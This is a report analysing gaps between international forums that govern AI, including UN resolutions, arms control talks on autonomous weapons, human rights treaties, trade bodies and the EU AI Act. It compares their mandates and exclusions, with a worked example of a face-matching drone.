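# Jurisdictional gaps when AI governance is split across separate international forums

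## What does it mean for a use of AI to fall between international forums?

States discuss or make international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several separate forums, which may be international bodies, treaty meetings or recurring processes. Diplomats discuss AI in weapons at arms control meetings. Human rights bodies deal with AI's effects on individuals, and trade, intellectual property and standards organisations deal with AI as a product, an invention or a piece of engineering. Each forum has its own members and its own mandate, which is whatever its founding text or its members authorise it to deal with. A use of AI falls between forums when it lies outside all of their mandates.

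Suppose one treaty governs AI in weapons during armed conflict. A second treaty protects people when governments use AI on them, but its scope clause, which defines what the treaty covers, excludes national security. Neither treaty would cover an intelligence agency that uses AI to track foreigners in peacetime. Each treaty might work as its drafters intended, and a lawyer who read only one would notice nothing wrong.

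The agency in this example would still be subject to law. Some rules bind all states, whatever treaties they have joined. In 2006 the chairman of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, told delegates that this general law "remains the thread" among the specialised parts, according to a United Nations press release. Any state can also pass its own laws on AI. But no international body in the example has the authority to write specific, common rules. This matters most when one state's use of AI affects people in another, or when no state wants to restrain itself alone.

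### Where mandates come from

Scholars of international relations use "regime" to mean something wider than an organisation. Orsini (2023), in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, quotes the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition, under which a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, stated or unstated, that leads states and other actors to expect much the same of one another in some field of international affairs. The Antarctic Treaty and the Geneva Conventions are examples. A regime may have a large organisation at its centre, or only a text and the habits of the officials who apply it.

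States create international organisations for particular purposes, and those purposes limit what the organisations can do. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied this principle in its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, reasoning that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use was lawful, so the question of lawfulness lay outside the WHO's field. The Court said that international organisations "do not, unlike States, possess a general competence". They have only the powers that states give them, a rule lawyers call the principle of speciality. According to the ICJ's summary of the case, the limits of those powers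 depend on the common interests of the states that granted them.

The UN General Assembly had put a closely related question to the same Court, which answered it. By the narrowest of majorities, the judges held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally breach the law of armed conflict, with one apparent exception. The WHO's lack of authority therefore left no gap in that instance, because the General Assembly had the standing that the WHO lacked. Anyone who says that a use of AI falls between forums has to check every forum that might plausibly cover it.

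A national legislature can pass laws on almost any subject, so it can usually assign an unclaimed problem to an existing agency or create a new one. The UN is the nearest international equivalent, and its General Assembly can discuss nearly anything. But as the United Nations Intellectual History Project's *The UN's Role in Global Governance* points out, UN bodies other than the Security Council can only make recommendations, and the member states carry out most UN policy themselves. An international forum therefore takes up a new problem when enough of its own members agree to, and members of each forum can say, often with some justification, that the problem belongs to another one.

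### Regime complexes, and the reverse case

Most academic writing on divided governance is about the opposite problem, too many bodies governing one issue. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) found that control over seeds and plant genes was split among five "elemental regimes". Agriculture ministries dominated the talks at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Environment ministries ran the Convention on Biological Diversity, trade negotiators and patent lawyers ran the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and plant breeders had a treaty that largely suited them. The fifth regime was a network of crop research centres. A decision in one forum did not automatically extend to the others or override them. Raustiala and Victor called this a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions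 governing a particular issue-area".

Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, kept the core of that definition and added that the array must include more than one international agreement or authority. Their article also responds to a rival definition from Orsini and two colleagues, who proposed in 2013 that a regime complex is a network of three or more regimes on a common subject, with overlapping membership, whose interactions people recognise as potentially problematic. This rival definition requires the institutions to interact and drops the absence of hierarchy as an "ambiguous and unnecessary" condition.

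Alter and Raustiala disagree on both counts. For them, overlapping authority is enough, even if the institutions have no dealings with one another. They also think the absence of hierarchy drives the politics, because states have no agreed way to decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. As evidence, they give three claims to supremacy. Article 103 of the UN Charter places the Charter above other treaties, the doctrine of *jus cogens* places certain basic principles above everything else, and the European Union's Court of Justice insists that EU law and human rights obligations come before conflicting international law. These claims cannot all be right, and states and courts contest them. C. Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt instead treat hierarchy as something that varies between complexes. Other scholars prefer the term "fragmentation". Orsini reports that they doubt there is always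 a structure to name, because states and organisations are often unaware of one.

Hierarchy looks like the more useful of the two conditions for studying gaps. Interaction requires two bodies to meet, so where no body has authority there is no interaction, and perhaps nobody notices the gap. An authority above the forums could assign the neglected issue to one of them, but it would need the power to assign issues and not just a rule of precedence such as Article 103. That article ranks conflicting obligations, and in a gap there are no obligations to rank.

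Both definitions describe an issue that at least two bodies claim, but the same division of labour can also leave an issue that no body claims. In Raustiala and Victor's account, a gene from a rainforest plant came under five regimes. No regime governed the collection of genes from organisms in the high seas, the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction. Greiber's *Existing Regulatory, Institutional and General Governance Gaps*, a briefing written while the UN was still deciding whether to negotiate a new ocean treaty, listed the search for useful genes among the activities there without specific international rules. According to the briefing, the International Seabed Authority had a mandate over minerals, regional bodies managed fisheries, and the International Maritime Organization dealt with pollution from ships and the dumping of waste. The Convention on Biological Diversity had little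 authority that far from shore.

In both cases, states had divided the work by subject and by territory. A seed is a crop, an invention, a traded good and part of an ecosystem, so several forums claimed authority over it. Genes on the high seas matched none of the listed subjects, and the one convention that might have covered them applied mostly within national boundaries. Treaty drafters can widen such gaps through what Raustiala and Victor call savings clauses, which separate one treaty's scope from another's to prevent conflict. If both treaties avoid the area where their scopes meet, neither covers it. Alter and Raustiala mention goals that "fall through the cracks" between mandates, but their subject is overlap and they do not develop the point.

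### Four kinds of gap

The United Nations' *Global overview of ocean governance* counts 57 global treaties on the sea besides the main one, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so a shortage of treaties does not explain the trouble on the high seas. Yet about 64% of the ocean lies beyond national jurisdiction. IUCN's *Regulatory and Governance Gaps in the International Regime* (2008) records that a UN working group that met in 2008 had on its agenda whether there was a "regulatory or governance gap" there. The word "gap" covered at least four different situations.

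A mandate gap is a use that no forum is authorised to regulate, or that every relevant scope clause excludes. This is a jurisdictional gap in the strict sense. Collecting genes on the high seas was one, at least under the mandates Greiber described.

A rule gap exists when a forum has the authority to regulate a use but has adopted no rule. The Law of the Sea Convention, for example, requires states to assess how activities under their control may affect the marine environment. Its parties could have agreed on how to do these assessments, but when Greiber wrote, they had no global procedure or standard for them on the high seas, and practice was inconsistent.

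In a membership gap, a rule covers a use of AI but does not bind the states or companies that matter most. Agreements to protect regional seas, for example, bind only the states that join them, so a ship from a non-member state may lawfully do things that ships from member states may not. Fisheries are a partial exception. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to comply with a regional fisheries body's conservation measures even if they stay out of that body, but this applies only to states that have joined the Agreement.

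The last kind is an enforcement gap, where a rule covers a use of AI but nobody monitors compliance or applies the rule. On the high seas, for example, a ship is mainly the responsibility of its flag state, the country that registered it. Greiber notes that relying on flag states alone can fail when a government has little capacity or desire to police its ships.

The distinction between a mandate gap and a rule gap is the hardest to draw, because founding texts are often vague and members read them to suit their interests. A state that dislikes a proposed rule may argue that the forum has no authority over the subject, while the rule's supporters say that the forum has the authority and has failed to use it. Somewhat similarly, in the nuclear weapons case the WHO's assembly thought its question fell within its field, and a court disagreed. In most forums no court rules on such disputes, so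 whether a gap counts as a mandate gap or a rule gap can depend on whose reading one accepts.

### How the four kinds relate to Weiss and Thakur's five gaps

The best-known earlier list of gaps, in Weiss and Thakur's *Global Governance and the UN* (2010), is wider in scope. The book examines how far the UN has filled five gaps between global problems and the available solutions. The table pairs each gap, as the United Nations Intellectual History Project summarises it, with the nearest of the four kinds above.

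| Gap in global governance | What is missing | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Agreement on the nature, causes or size of a problem, or on the remedy | None, though it may help to explain any of them |
| Norms | A generally accepted standard of behaviour | Rule gap, in part |
| Policy | Agreed principles and goals, and a programme to carry them out | Rule gap |
| Institutions | A body with overall responsibility, key member states, or adequate resources | Mandate gap or membership gap |
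| Compliance | Implementation, monitoring or enforcement | Enforcement gap |

The two lists match only loosely because they cover different things. Weiss and Thakur follow a problem from the moment people notice it to the moment states act on it, and a failure of jurisdiction is only one of the things that can go wrong along the way. Their category of institutions is hard to apply here because it includes both the control of nuclear weapons, which has no overarching global institution, and the World Trade Organization before China joined. Making up for a missing body takes a new or wider mandate, while bringing in a missing member means persuading one government to join, possibly by offering something in return. It is better to keep mandate gaps and membership gaps apart, because this difference matters most when asking which mechanism might help.

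Weiss and Thakur judge that the UN has generally done better at supplying knowledge and norms than at making decisions "with teeth" and acting on them. A declaration of broad principles may fill a normative gap in their sense but leave the rule gap open, if it does not settle what anyone must do in a particular case.

### When a gap counts as closed

Governments have reasons to call a gap closed early. Alter and Raustiala observe that political leaders can claim credit for belonging to institutions that address a problem on paper, then blame those institutions when the problem persists. Under a stricter test, a gap is closed only after a forum accepts jurisdiction over the use, the forum adopts a rule, and behaviour changes.

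Documents can settle the first two steps. An amended mandate, a new treaty or a recorded decision shows that a forum has accepted jurisdiction. The text of the rule shows whether the forum has moved beyond discussion, though a forum may also accept another organisation's rules in place of its own, which scholars call deference. It is harder to judge whether the rule has changed behaviour, because states and companies may act differently for other reasons, such as falling costs or a technology going out of fashion. The evidence is stronger where those under the rule change course and comparable actors outside it do not. Membership and enforcement gaps tend to appear only at this third step, because a rule can look complete on paper while the most important states stay outside it or ignore it.

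The high seas also provide an unfinished case. In 2023, fifteen years after the working group had the question of a gap on its agenda, states adopted a treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Traité haute mer* (2026), and it allows for protected areas outside national waters. The High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that it had 100 parties by 23 September. The first step is complete, because a forum now has authority over the subject. The second is only partly complete. The treaty sets general rules, but any protected area under it has to wait for the parties' first conference in January 2027, and the results of the third step cannot be measured yet.

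## Which forums govern AI now, and where does each one's mandate stop?

The UN General Assembly comes closest of any existing forum to having authority over AI as a whole, because its agenda is almost unlimited. Its 193 members have nevertheless split the subject into civilian and military AI. Most other forums draw roughly the same line, but they word it differently and exclude different activities.

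### How the General Assembly divides the subject

The UN General Assembly addressed civilian AI first. In March 2024 it adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) without a vote. The resolution encourages governments to regulate AI, test it for risks and help developing countries gain access to it. It defines the systems in its title as "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". However, one paragraph calls on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and it refers only to "artificial intelligence systems", without the three adjectives that trigger the definition. Read literally, that paragraph could cover military AI too, but few governments are likely to accept that reading because the rest of the resolution so plainly concerns development.

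On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other groups together for up to two days a year. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits its own scope and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain".

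Negotiators tightened this wording in stages. In the Assembly's second revised draft, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the two bodies. The third revision applied the limit to the resolution, and the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended it to the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. Under the second draft, a Panel member could have argued that the limit covered only the Compact and that the Panel could still study military AI. The final text rules that argument out, although the limit is in the preamble, not the numbered decisions. The Assembly can reconsider the terms when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which starts in September 2027.

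The Assembly handles military AI separately, through its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Assembly took up the subject only in 2024, and until then several groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), reverses the civilian clause: it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". It also asked the Secretary-General for a report "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and a group of experts under a separate treaty was already discussing them.

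Neither resolution defines the military domain, although on paper the two mandates leave no gap or overlap, since anything that is not military is civilian. The Office for Disarmament Affairs counts counter-piracy, counter-terrorism operations and border security among the applications of military AI, but in many countries police or civilian border guards do that work. A government asked about a border surveillance system could therefore describe it as military in one forum and civilian in the other, and nobody has the job of deciding which description is right.

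The military resolutions, like the civilian ones, are only recommendations. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against its 2025 successor because it feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United Nations reports that the successor still passed by 167 votes to 5. A companion resolution called for human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, but six of the nine states known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons voted against it.

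The 2025 resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. That autumn the Assembly adopted another version, again sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported the launch of a new UN initiative on the subject. None of these steps has produced a binding rule.

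The civilian track is now contested too. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union both objected on grounds of process and balance, and no reported objection concerned the draft's exclusion of military AI.

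### Arms control and security forums

On autonomous weapons, the Assembly defers to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols binding on the states that accept them. No protocol covers autonomous weapons, so the CCW has a rule gap there. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In November 2026, its members agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules.

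The CCW covers only conventional weapons, which leaves nuclear, chemical and biological arms to other treaties. Article 1 also limits it to armed conflict. The original article covered wars between states and certain wars of national liberation. A 2001 amendment added civil wars for parties that accept it, but excludes "situations of internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A police force's use of an autonomous weapon against rioters would therefore fall outside the treaty, even if an army could not lawfully use the same weapon in war.

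The third limit is the expert group's mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". A decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets but leaves the formal decision to a person, is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The parties could widen the mandate, but only by consensus. Discussion of autonomous weapons has also spread beyond the CCW, expanding from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad support in the General Assembly. The Assembly has more members than the CCW and doesn't need consensus, but it cannot make its resolutions binding.

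The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits cover some of what the CCW leaves out. The Netherlands held the first in 2023, and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. The summits address military AI in general, including logistics, intelligence and decision support, and the third summit's text refers to risks "across various facets of the military domain" (REAIM, 2026). Any state may attend, but endorsing a summit's text is a political commitment with no legal force. At the third summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text. The United States and China, the two largest developers of AI, did not.

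Export controls govern who may receive a technology and leave its use to other forums. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include Russia and the United States but not China or Israel. Members agree on common lists by consensus, but each applies them through its own law "on the basis of national discretion", so the lists are not internationally binding. They cover AI mainly through hardware such as advanced chips and computers. A general note to the lists exempts software "in the public domain", which probably includes any model that a developer publishes for anyone to download without restriction, whatever the model can do.

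### Human rights forums

The most detailed international text on AI and individual rights is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a 46-member human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. Its Convention requires parties to protect privacy, equality and human dignity wherever AI systems affect them, to assess risks, and to offer remedies to people whose rights are violated. Article 3, which defines the scope, treats four kinds of activity differently from the ordinary case of a public authority using AI.

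Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". This exclusion is unconditional, and the parties have no choice about applying it.

The national security clause is looser. A party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", so a government may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The exemption comes "with the understanding" that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The Convention defines neither national security nor the boundary between security and ordinary policing. It also gives no international body the power to check whether a party has claimed the exemption honestly. Each party sets up its own oversight mechanism, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of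 their choice. They must report regularly on how they apply the treaty to public authorities and private actors, but the reporting article does not require them to list exempted activities.

Human rights law still applies to the exempted activities, but it does not include the Convention's specific duties, such as documenting a system well enough for someone to contest its decisions. A person flagged by an intelligence agency's software would keep the general right to privacy but could lose those more practical protections.

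The treaty has a softer rule for private companies than for the state. Each party "shall apply" the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations. Norway chose to apply the obligations, as did the EU, through its own AI law. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. Two companies that offer the same product in Norway and Ukraine could therefore face quite different duties under one treaty.

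The last of the four kinds is research on systems "not yet made available for use", which Article 3 excludes unless testing could itself interfere with rights. This exclusion would generally cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model for internal purposes, though a dispute could arise over whether use by the laboratory's own staff makes a system available. The Convention permits no reservations to these clauses. Its only reservation lets federal states limit their undertakings on matters that belong to their constituent states.

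The Convention is not in force as of December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of about three months. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the other four must come from states that are. On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only that ratification and 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Even if the other four had arrived the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

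Several websites have reported otherwise. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), for instance, was later updated to give 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and to include the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the ratifying states. The treaty database lists the United Kingdom and Norway as signatories only and has no separate entry for France.

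Even in force, the treaty would have a membership gap, because China, India and Russia have not signed. A state that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. The EU's ratification covers only matters within the EU's own competence, and its founding treaties leave national security to each member state.

The other two human rights forums have wider membership or cover more subjects, but they cannot make binding decisions. The General Assembly elects the 47 states on the UN Human Rights Council. The Council's 2006 founding resolution makes it responsible for promoting respect for "all human rights and fundamental freedoms for all", with no exception for defence or security. In 2022 the Council adopted a resolution on new technologies in the military domain and asked its advisory committee for a study. Of the bodies described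 here, it probably has the best claim to examine military and intelligence uses of AI from the standpoint of the people affected. It can investigate and recommend, but some governments object that the conduct of war belongs to arms control bodies or to the law of armed conflict.

Members of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It addresses ethical questions about AI "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", which makes it hard to say where its scope ends. UNESCO has no authority over weapons or policing, yet its members agreed that AI systems should not be used for "mass surveillance purposes" and that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to them. The Recommendation could cover these subjects, which stricter texts exclude, partly because it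 does not bind the governments that approved it. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time, rejoined in 2023, and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Trade, intellectual property and standards bodies

Trade agreements have the strongest legal force of the texts in this group, but they do not regulate AI itself. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and its agreements limit what governments may do to imported goods and services. A member could complain if another banned foreign medical software, but a hospital's misuse of that software would fall outside the WTO's mandate. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", and the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers services except those supplied "in the exercise of governmental authority". An AI model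 that a customer uses over the internet may count as a service, while a robot containing the same model is a product, and the two agreements impose different duties.

Both the goods and services rules have security exceptions that let a member take certain actions "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". These free governments from trade obligations but do not limit what governments do with AI for security purposes, so the exceptions have the same effect here as an exclusion.

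Newer trade agreements have digital trade chapters that protect cross-border data flows and in some cases restrict government demands for source code. The digital chapter of the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, excludes government procurement and "information held or processed by or on behalf of a Party". It therefore does not cover state databases or much of what governments do with AI. A smaller pact, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement among Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, has an article on AI, but the article commits its parties only to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks.

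The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has more than 190 members and administers binding treaties on patents, copyright and related rights. Under its founding convention, its purpose is to promote "the protection of intellectual property throughout the world". It can discuss whether an AI system may be an inventor, or whether training a model on copyrighted books infringes copyright. It has held regular meetings on such questions since 2019 but has adopted no treaty on AI. Its mandate does not cover whether an invention is safe to use, even when its rules helped the inventor obtain a patent.

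The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Several non-members and the EU also adhere to them. Under the Principles, governments and companies should ensure that AI respects human rights, is transparent and remains accountable. No clause excludes military AI, but the OECD's mandate and habits limit the Principles in practice. Its founding purposes are economic, and its members have not used the Principles to judge one another's armed forces.

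In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The code applies directly to developers, whoever buys their systems, so in principle it covers the development of a model that is later supplied to an army. It does not cover how the army uses the model.

Standards bodies write the technical detail that other rules often lack. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards institutes, some of them private, rather than governments. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on "standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", which published a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The standard describes how an organisation of any type or size should manage its AI, but does not address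 which uses society should allow. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives such standards extra weight because it generally requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with more than 190 member states, issues technical recommendations and hosts the annual AI for Good summit. Its recommendations are also voluntary unless national law adopts them. Its constitution is binding, and under it members "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". The clause concerns only radio and predates today's AI by decades, but it shows that a technical body's founding text can also contain a military exclusion.

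### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is regional legislation that binds only within the EU legal order, but Article 2 applies it to any provider that places AI systems on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and users outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", so a recruitment firm on another continent that uses AI to rank candidates for a Paris employer may fall under it. The Act prohibits a few practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems, with fines for breaches, which gives it more force than anything else that deals with AI across borders.

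Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' competences over national security. It also does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exclusion therefore applies to a private contractor that builds targeting software for an army as it does to the army itself. It also covers a foreign supplier that has never sold its system in the EU, if the output is used there only for those purposes.

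The word "exclusively" makes the Act's exclusion narrower than the Framework Convention's. If a firm sells one facial recognition system to both a police force and an intelligence agency, the system remains subject to the Act's rules for police use. The Act's recitals add that a military system later put to civilian or law enforcement use comes within scope. The Convention's exclusion requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting national security, which can describe a good deal of police work as well. Because the EU applies the Convention to companies through the Act, the narrower wording will often apply to private firms inside the EU. Elsewhere, once the Convention is in force, the looser wording will apply on its own.

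### The forums compared

The table sets out the position as of early December 2026. "Excludes" includes both express exclusions and matters that lie beyond a forum's mandate.

| Forum or instrument | Members | Binding? | Covers | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, civilian track (including the Panel and Dialogue) | 193 UN members | No | AI in the "non-military domain" | Military AI |
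| General Assembly, First Committee track | 193 UN members | No | Military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons | AI in the "civilian domain" |
| CCW | 128 parties | Yes, through protocols; none on autonomous weapons | Conventional weapons in armed conflict; talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Riots and other internal disturbances; decision support lies outside the current talks |
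| REAIM | States that choose to take part; 35 endorsed the 2026 text | No | Military AI in general | Civilian AI |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | No; each applies the lists through national law | Exports of arms and listed dual-use items | Use after export; software in the public domain |
| Framework Convention on AI | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | Not in force | Public authorities and their contractors; softer duty for other private actors | National defence; national security at each party's choice; most research before release |
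| Human Rights Council | 47 elected states | No | All human rights | No subject expressly |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO members | No | Ethics of AI within UNESCO's mandate | Matters outside that mandate |
| WTO agreements | 166 members | Yes | Government measures affecting trade | Use of AI as such; non-commercial government services; security measures under exceptions |
| Digital trade chapters | Parties to each agreement | Mostly; AI articles are often soft | Data flows, digital products, some AI cooperation | In the CPTPP, government procurement and government-held information |
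| WIPO | More than 190 states | Its treaties, yes; none on AI | Patents, copyright and other intellectual property | Safety and permitted uses of AI |
| OECD AI Principles | 38 OECD members and other adherents | No | AI in general | Nothing expressly; the OECD's mandate is economic |
| G7 code of conduct | G7, for developers | No | Development of the most advanced AI | Conduct of the states that use it |
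| ISO standards | National standards institutes | No, unless a law or contract requires them | Technical and management standards | Decisions on which uses to permit |
| ITU recommendations | More than 190 states | No, unless national law adopts them | Telecommunications and related technology | Military radio installations, under the ITU constitution |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states, with effects on foreign firms | Yes | AI sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there | Exclusively military, defence or national security purposes |

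## Which uses of AI are left uncovered?

Suppose a company makes a small drone whose software compares the faces it films with a stored list and steers the drone towards anyone who matches. A buyer can add an explosive charge that goes off on arrival, or leave the drone unarmed and use it to follow people. The company sells the same product to an army, a border agency, a police force and an intelligence service, and also exports it. The international rules that apply to the drone and its code differ from sale to sale.

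Besides the forums' own texts, two bodies of general law matter here: international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which limits how the parties to a war may fight, and human rights law, which limits what governments may do to people in war and in peace. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is also relevant to the foreign sale. It obliges its parties to refuse certain arms exports and, for others, to assess the risk that the buyer will use the arms to commit serious violations.

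| Who uses the drone | What applies | What excludes the use | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An army in armed conflict | Humanitarian law; the CCW, which has no protocol on such weapons | EU AI Act; Framework Convention; General Assembly's civilian track | Rule gap |
| (b) A border agency | Human rights law; EU AI Act inside the EU; Framework Convention once in force | CCW, outside armed conflict; the Act and the Convention, if the purpose is national security | Rule gap, or nearly a mandate gap if the government calls the border a security matter |
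| (c) Domestic police | Human rights law; EU AI Act inside the EU; Framework Convention once in force | CCW; General Assembly's military track | Rule gap on the use of force |
| (d) An intelligence service | Human rights law, though states dispute whether it applies abroad | EU AI Act; Framework Convention, at each party's choice | Mandate gap, as far as binding rules on AI are concerned |
| (e) A foreign buyer | Export controls on listed goods; Arms Trade Treaty for some armed versions | EU AI Act, if neither the system nor its output comes to the EU | Membership gap for the drone, rule gap for the face-matching software |

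The army's drone comes closest to having its own rule. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting one, and its *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group refined this wording in September 2026. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of one of the group's last sessions, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on a system's purpose or main function. An army therefore could not exclude the drone from the definition by describing it as a surveillance aircraft.

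The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have picked, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack. A weapon that chooses within a class meets the definition, which implies that one sent against a group people have already picked may not. A commander who loads a single photograph into a drone has arguably chosen the target, but if the commander loads ten thousand faces and the drone attacks whichever one it meets first, the drone seems to be choosing. The chair's explanation leaves open how long the list must be before the system counts as choosing.

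Even a drone that meets the definition would not be specifically banned from targeting people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked states to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. The expert group has two more years of talks to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the group's mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

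Which rules apply at the border depends largely on how the government describes its own agency, as with the General Assembly's two tracks. The EU AI Act lists border control as a high-risk area, so a civilian agency flying a border drone in an EU country would have to meet the Act's requirements, while a ministry using the same drone exclusively for national security would not.

### Software that recommends targets

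If targeting software is not part of a drone and only adds a name or a building to a list, leaving an officer to decide whether to attack, it is a decision-support system. The CCW talks leave out such systems, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each recommendation.

AI decision support systems are probably more common in current wars than fully autonomous weapons. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) reviews reported cases in the United States, in Ukraine and in Israel's war in Gaza, where the Israeli army used systems known as Gospel and Lavender. Yet according to *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, diplomatic talks on military AI began about fifteen years ago and until recently dealt largely with autonomous weapons, a narrow subset of its uses.

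Decision support has a rule gap, not a mandate gap, because the UN General Assembly's First Committee can discuss it. The General Assembly's *A/RES/80/57* still keeps autonomous weapons apart from the rest of military AI by calling on the CCW's parties to finish their work on those weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had warned in *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) that states might be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions.

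The CCW group's draft advises states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, but only in autonomous weapons. The advice matters at least as much for decision-support systems, where the person who approves the target is the main safeguard. A US-led political declaration of 2023 calls for training against automation bias across military AI, but it is voluntary and no state has proposed to turn it into a treaty.

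Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision support can degrade the human judgement needed to comply with the law. It attributes this to automation bias, the opacity of machine learning, and the use of statistical inference where the law calls for a qualitative judgement. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the organisation Article 36, proposes rules to address this problem. The organisation wants states to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, and to be open about which targeting functions they use and what harm results. It also wants people to have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in military systems, though this right would be hard to exercise against a foreign army.

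### Maven and the Minab school strike

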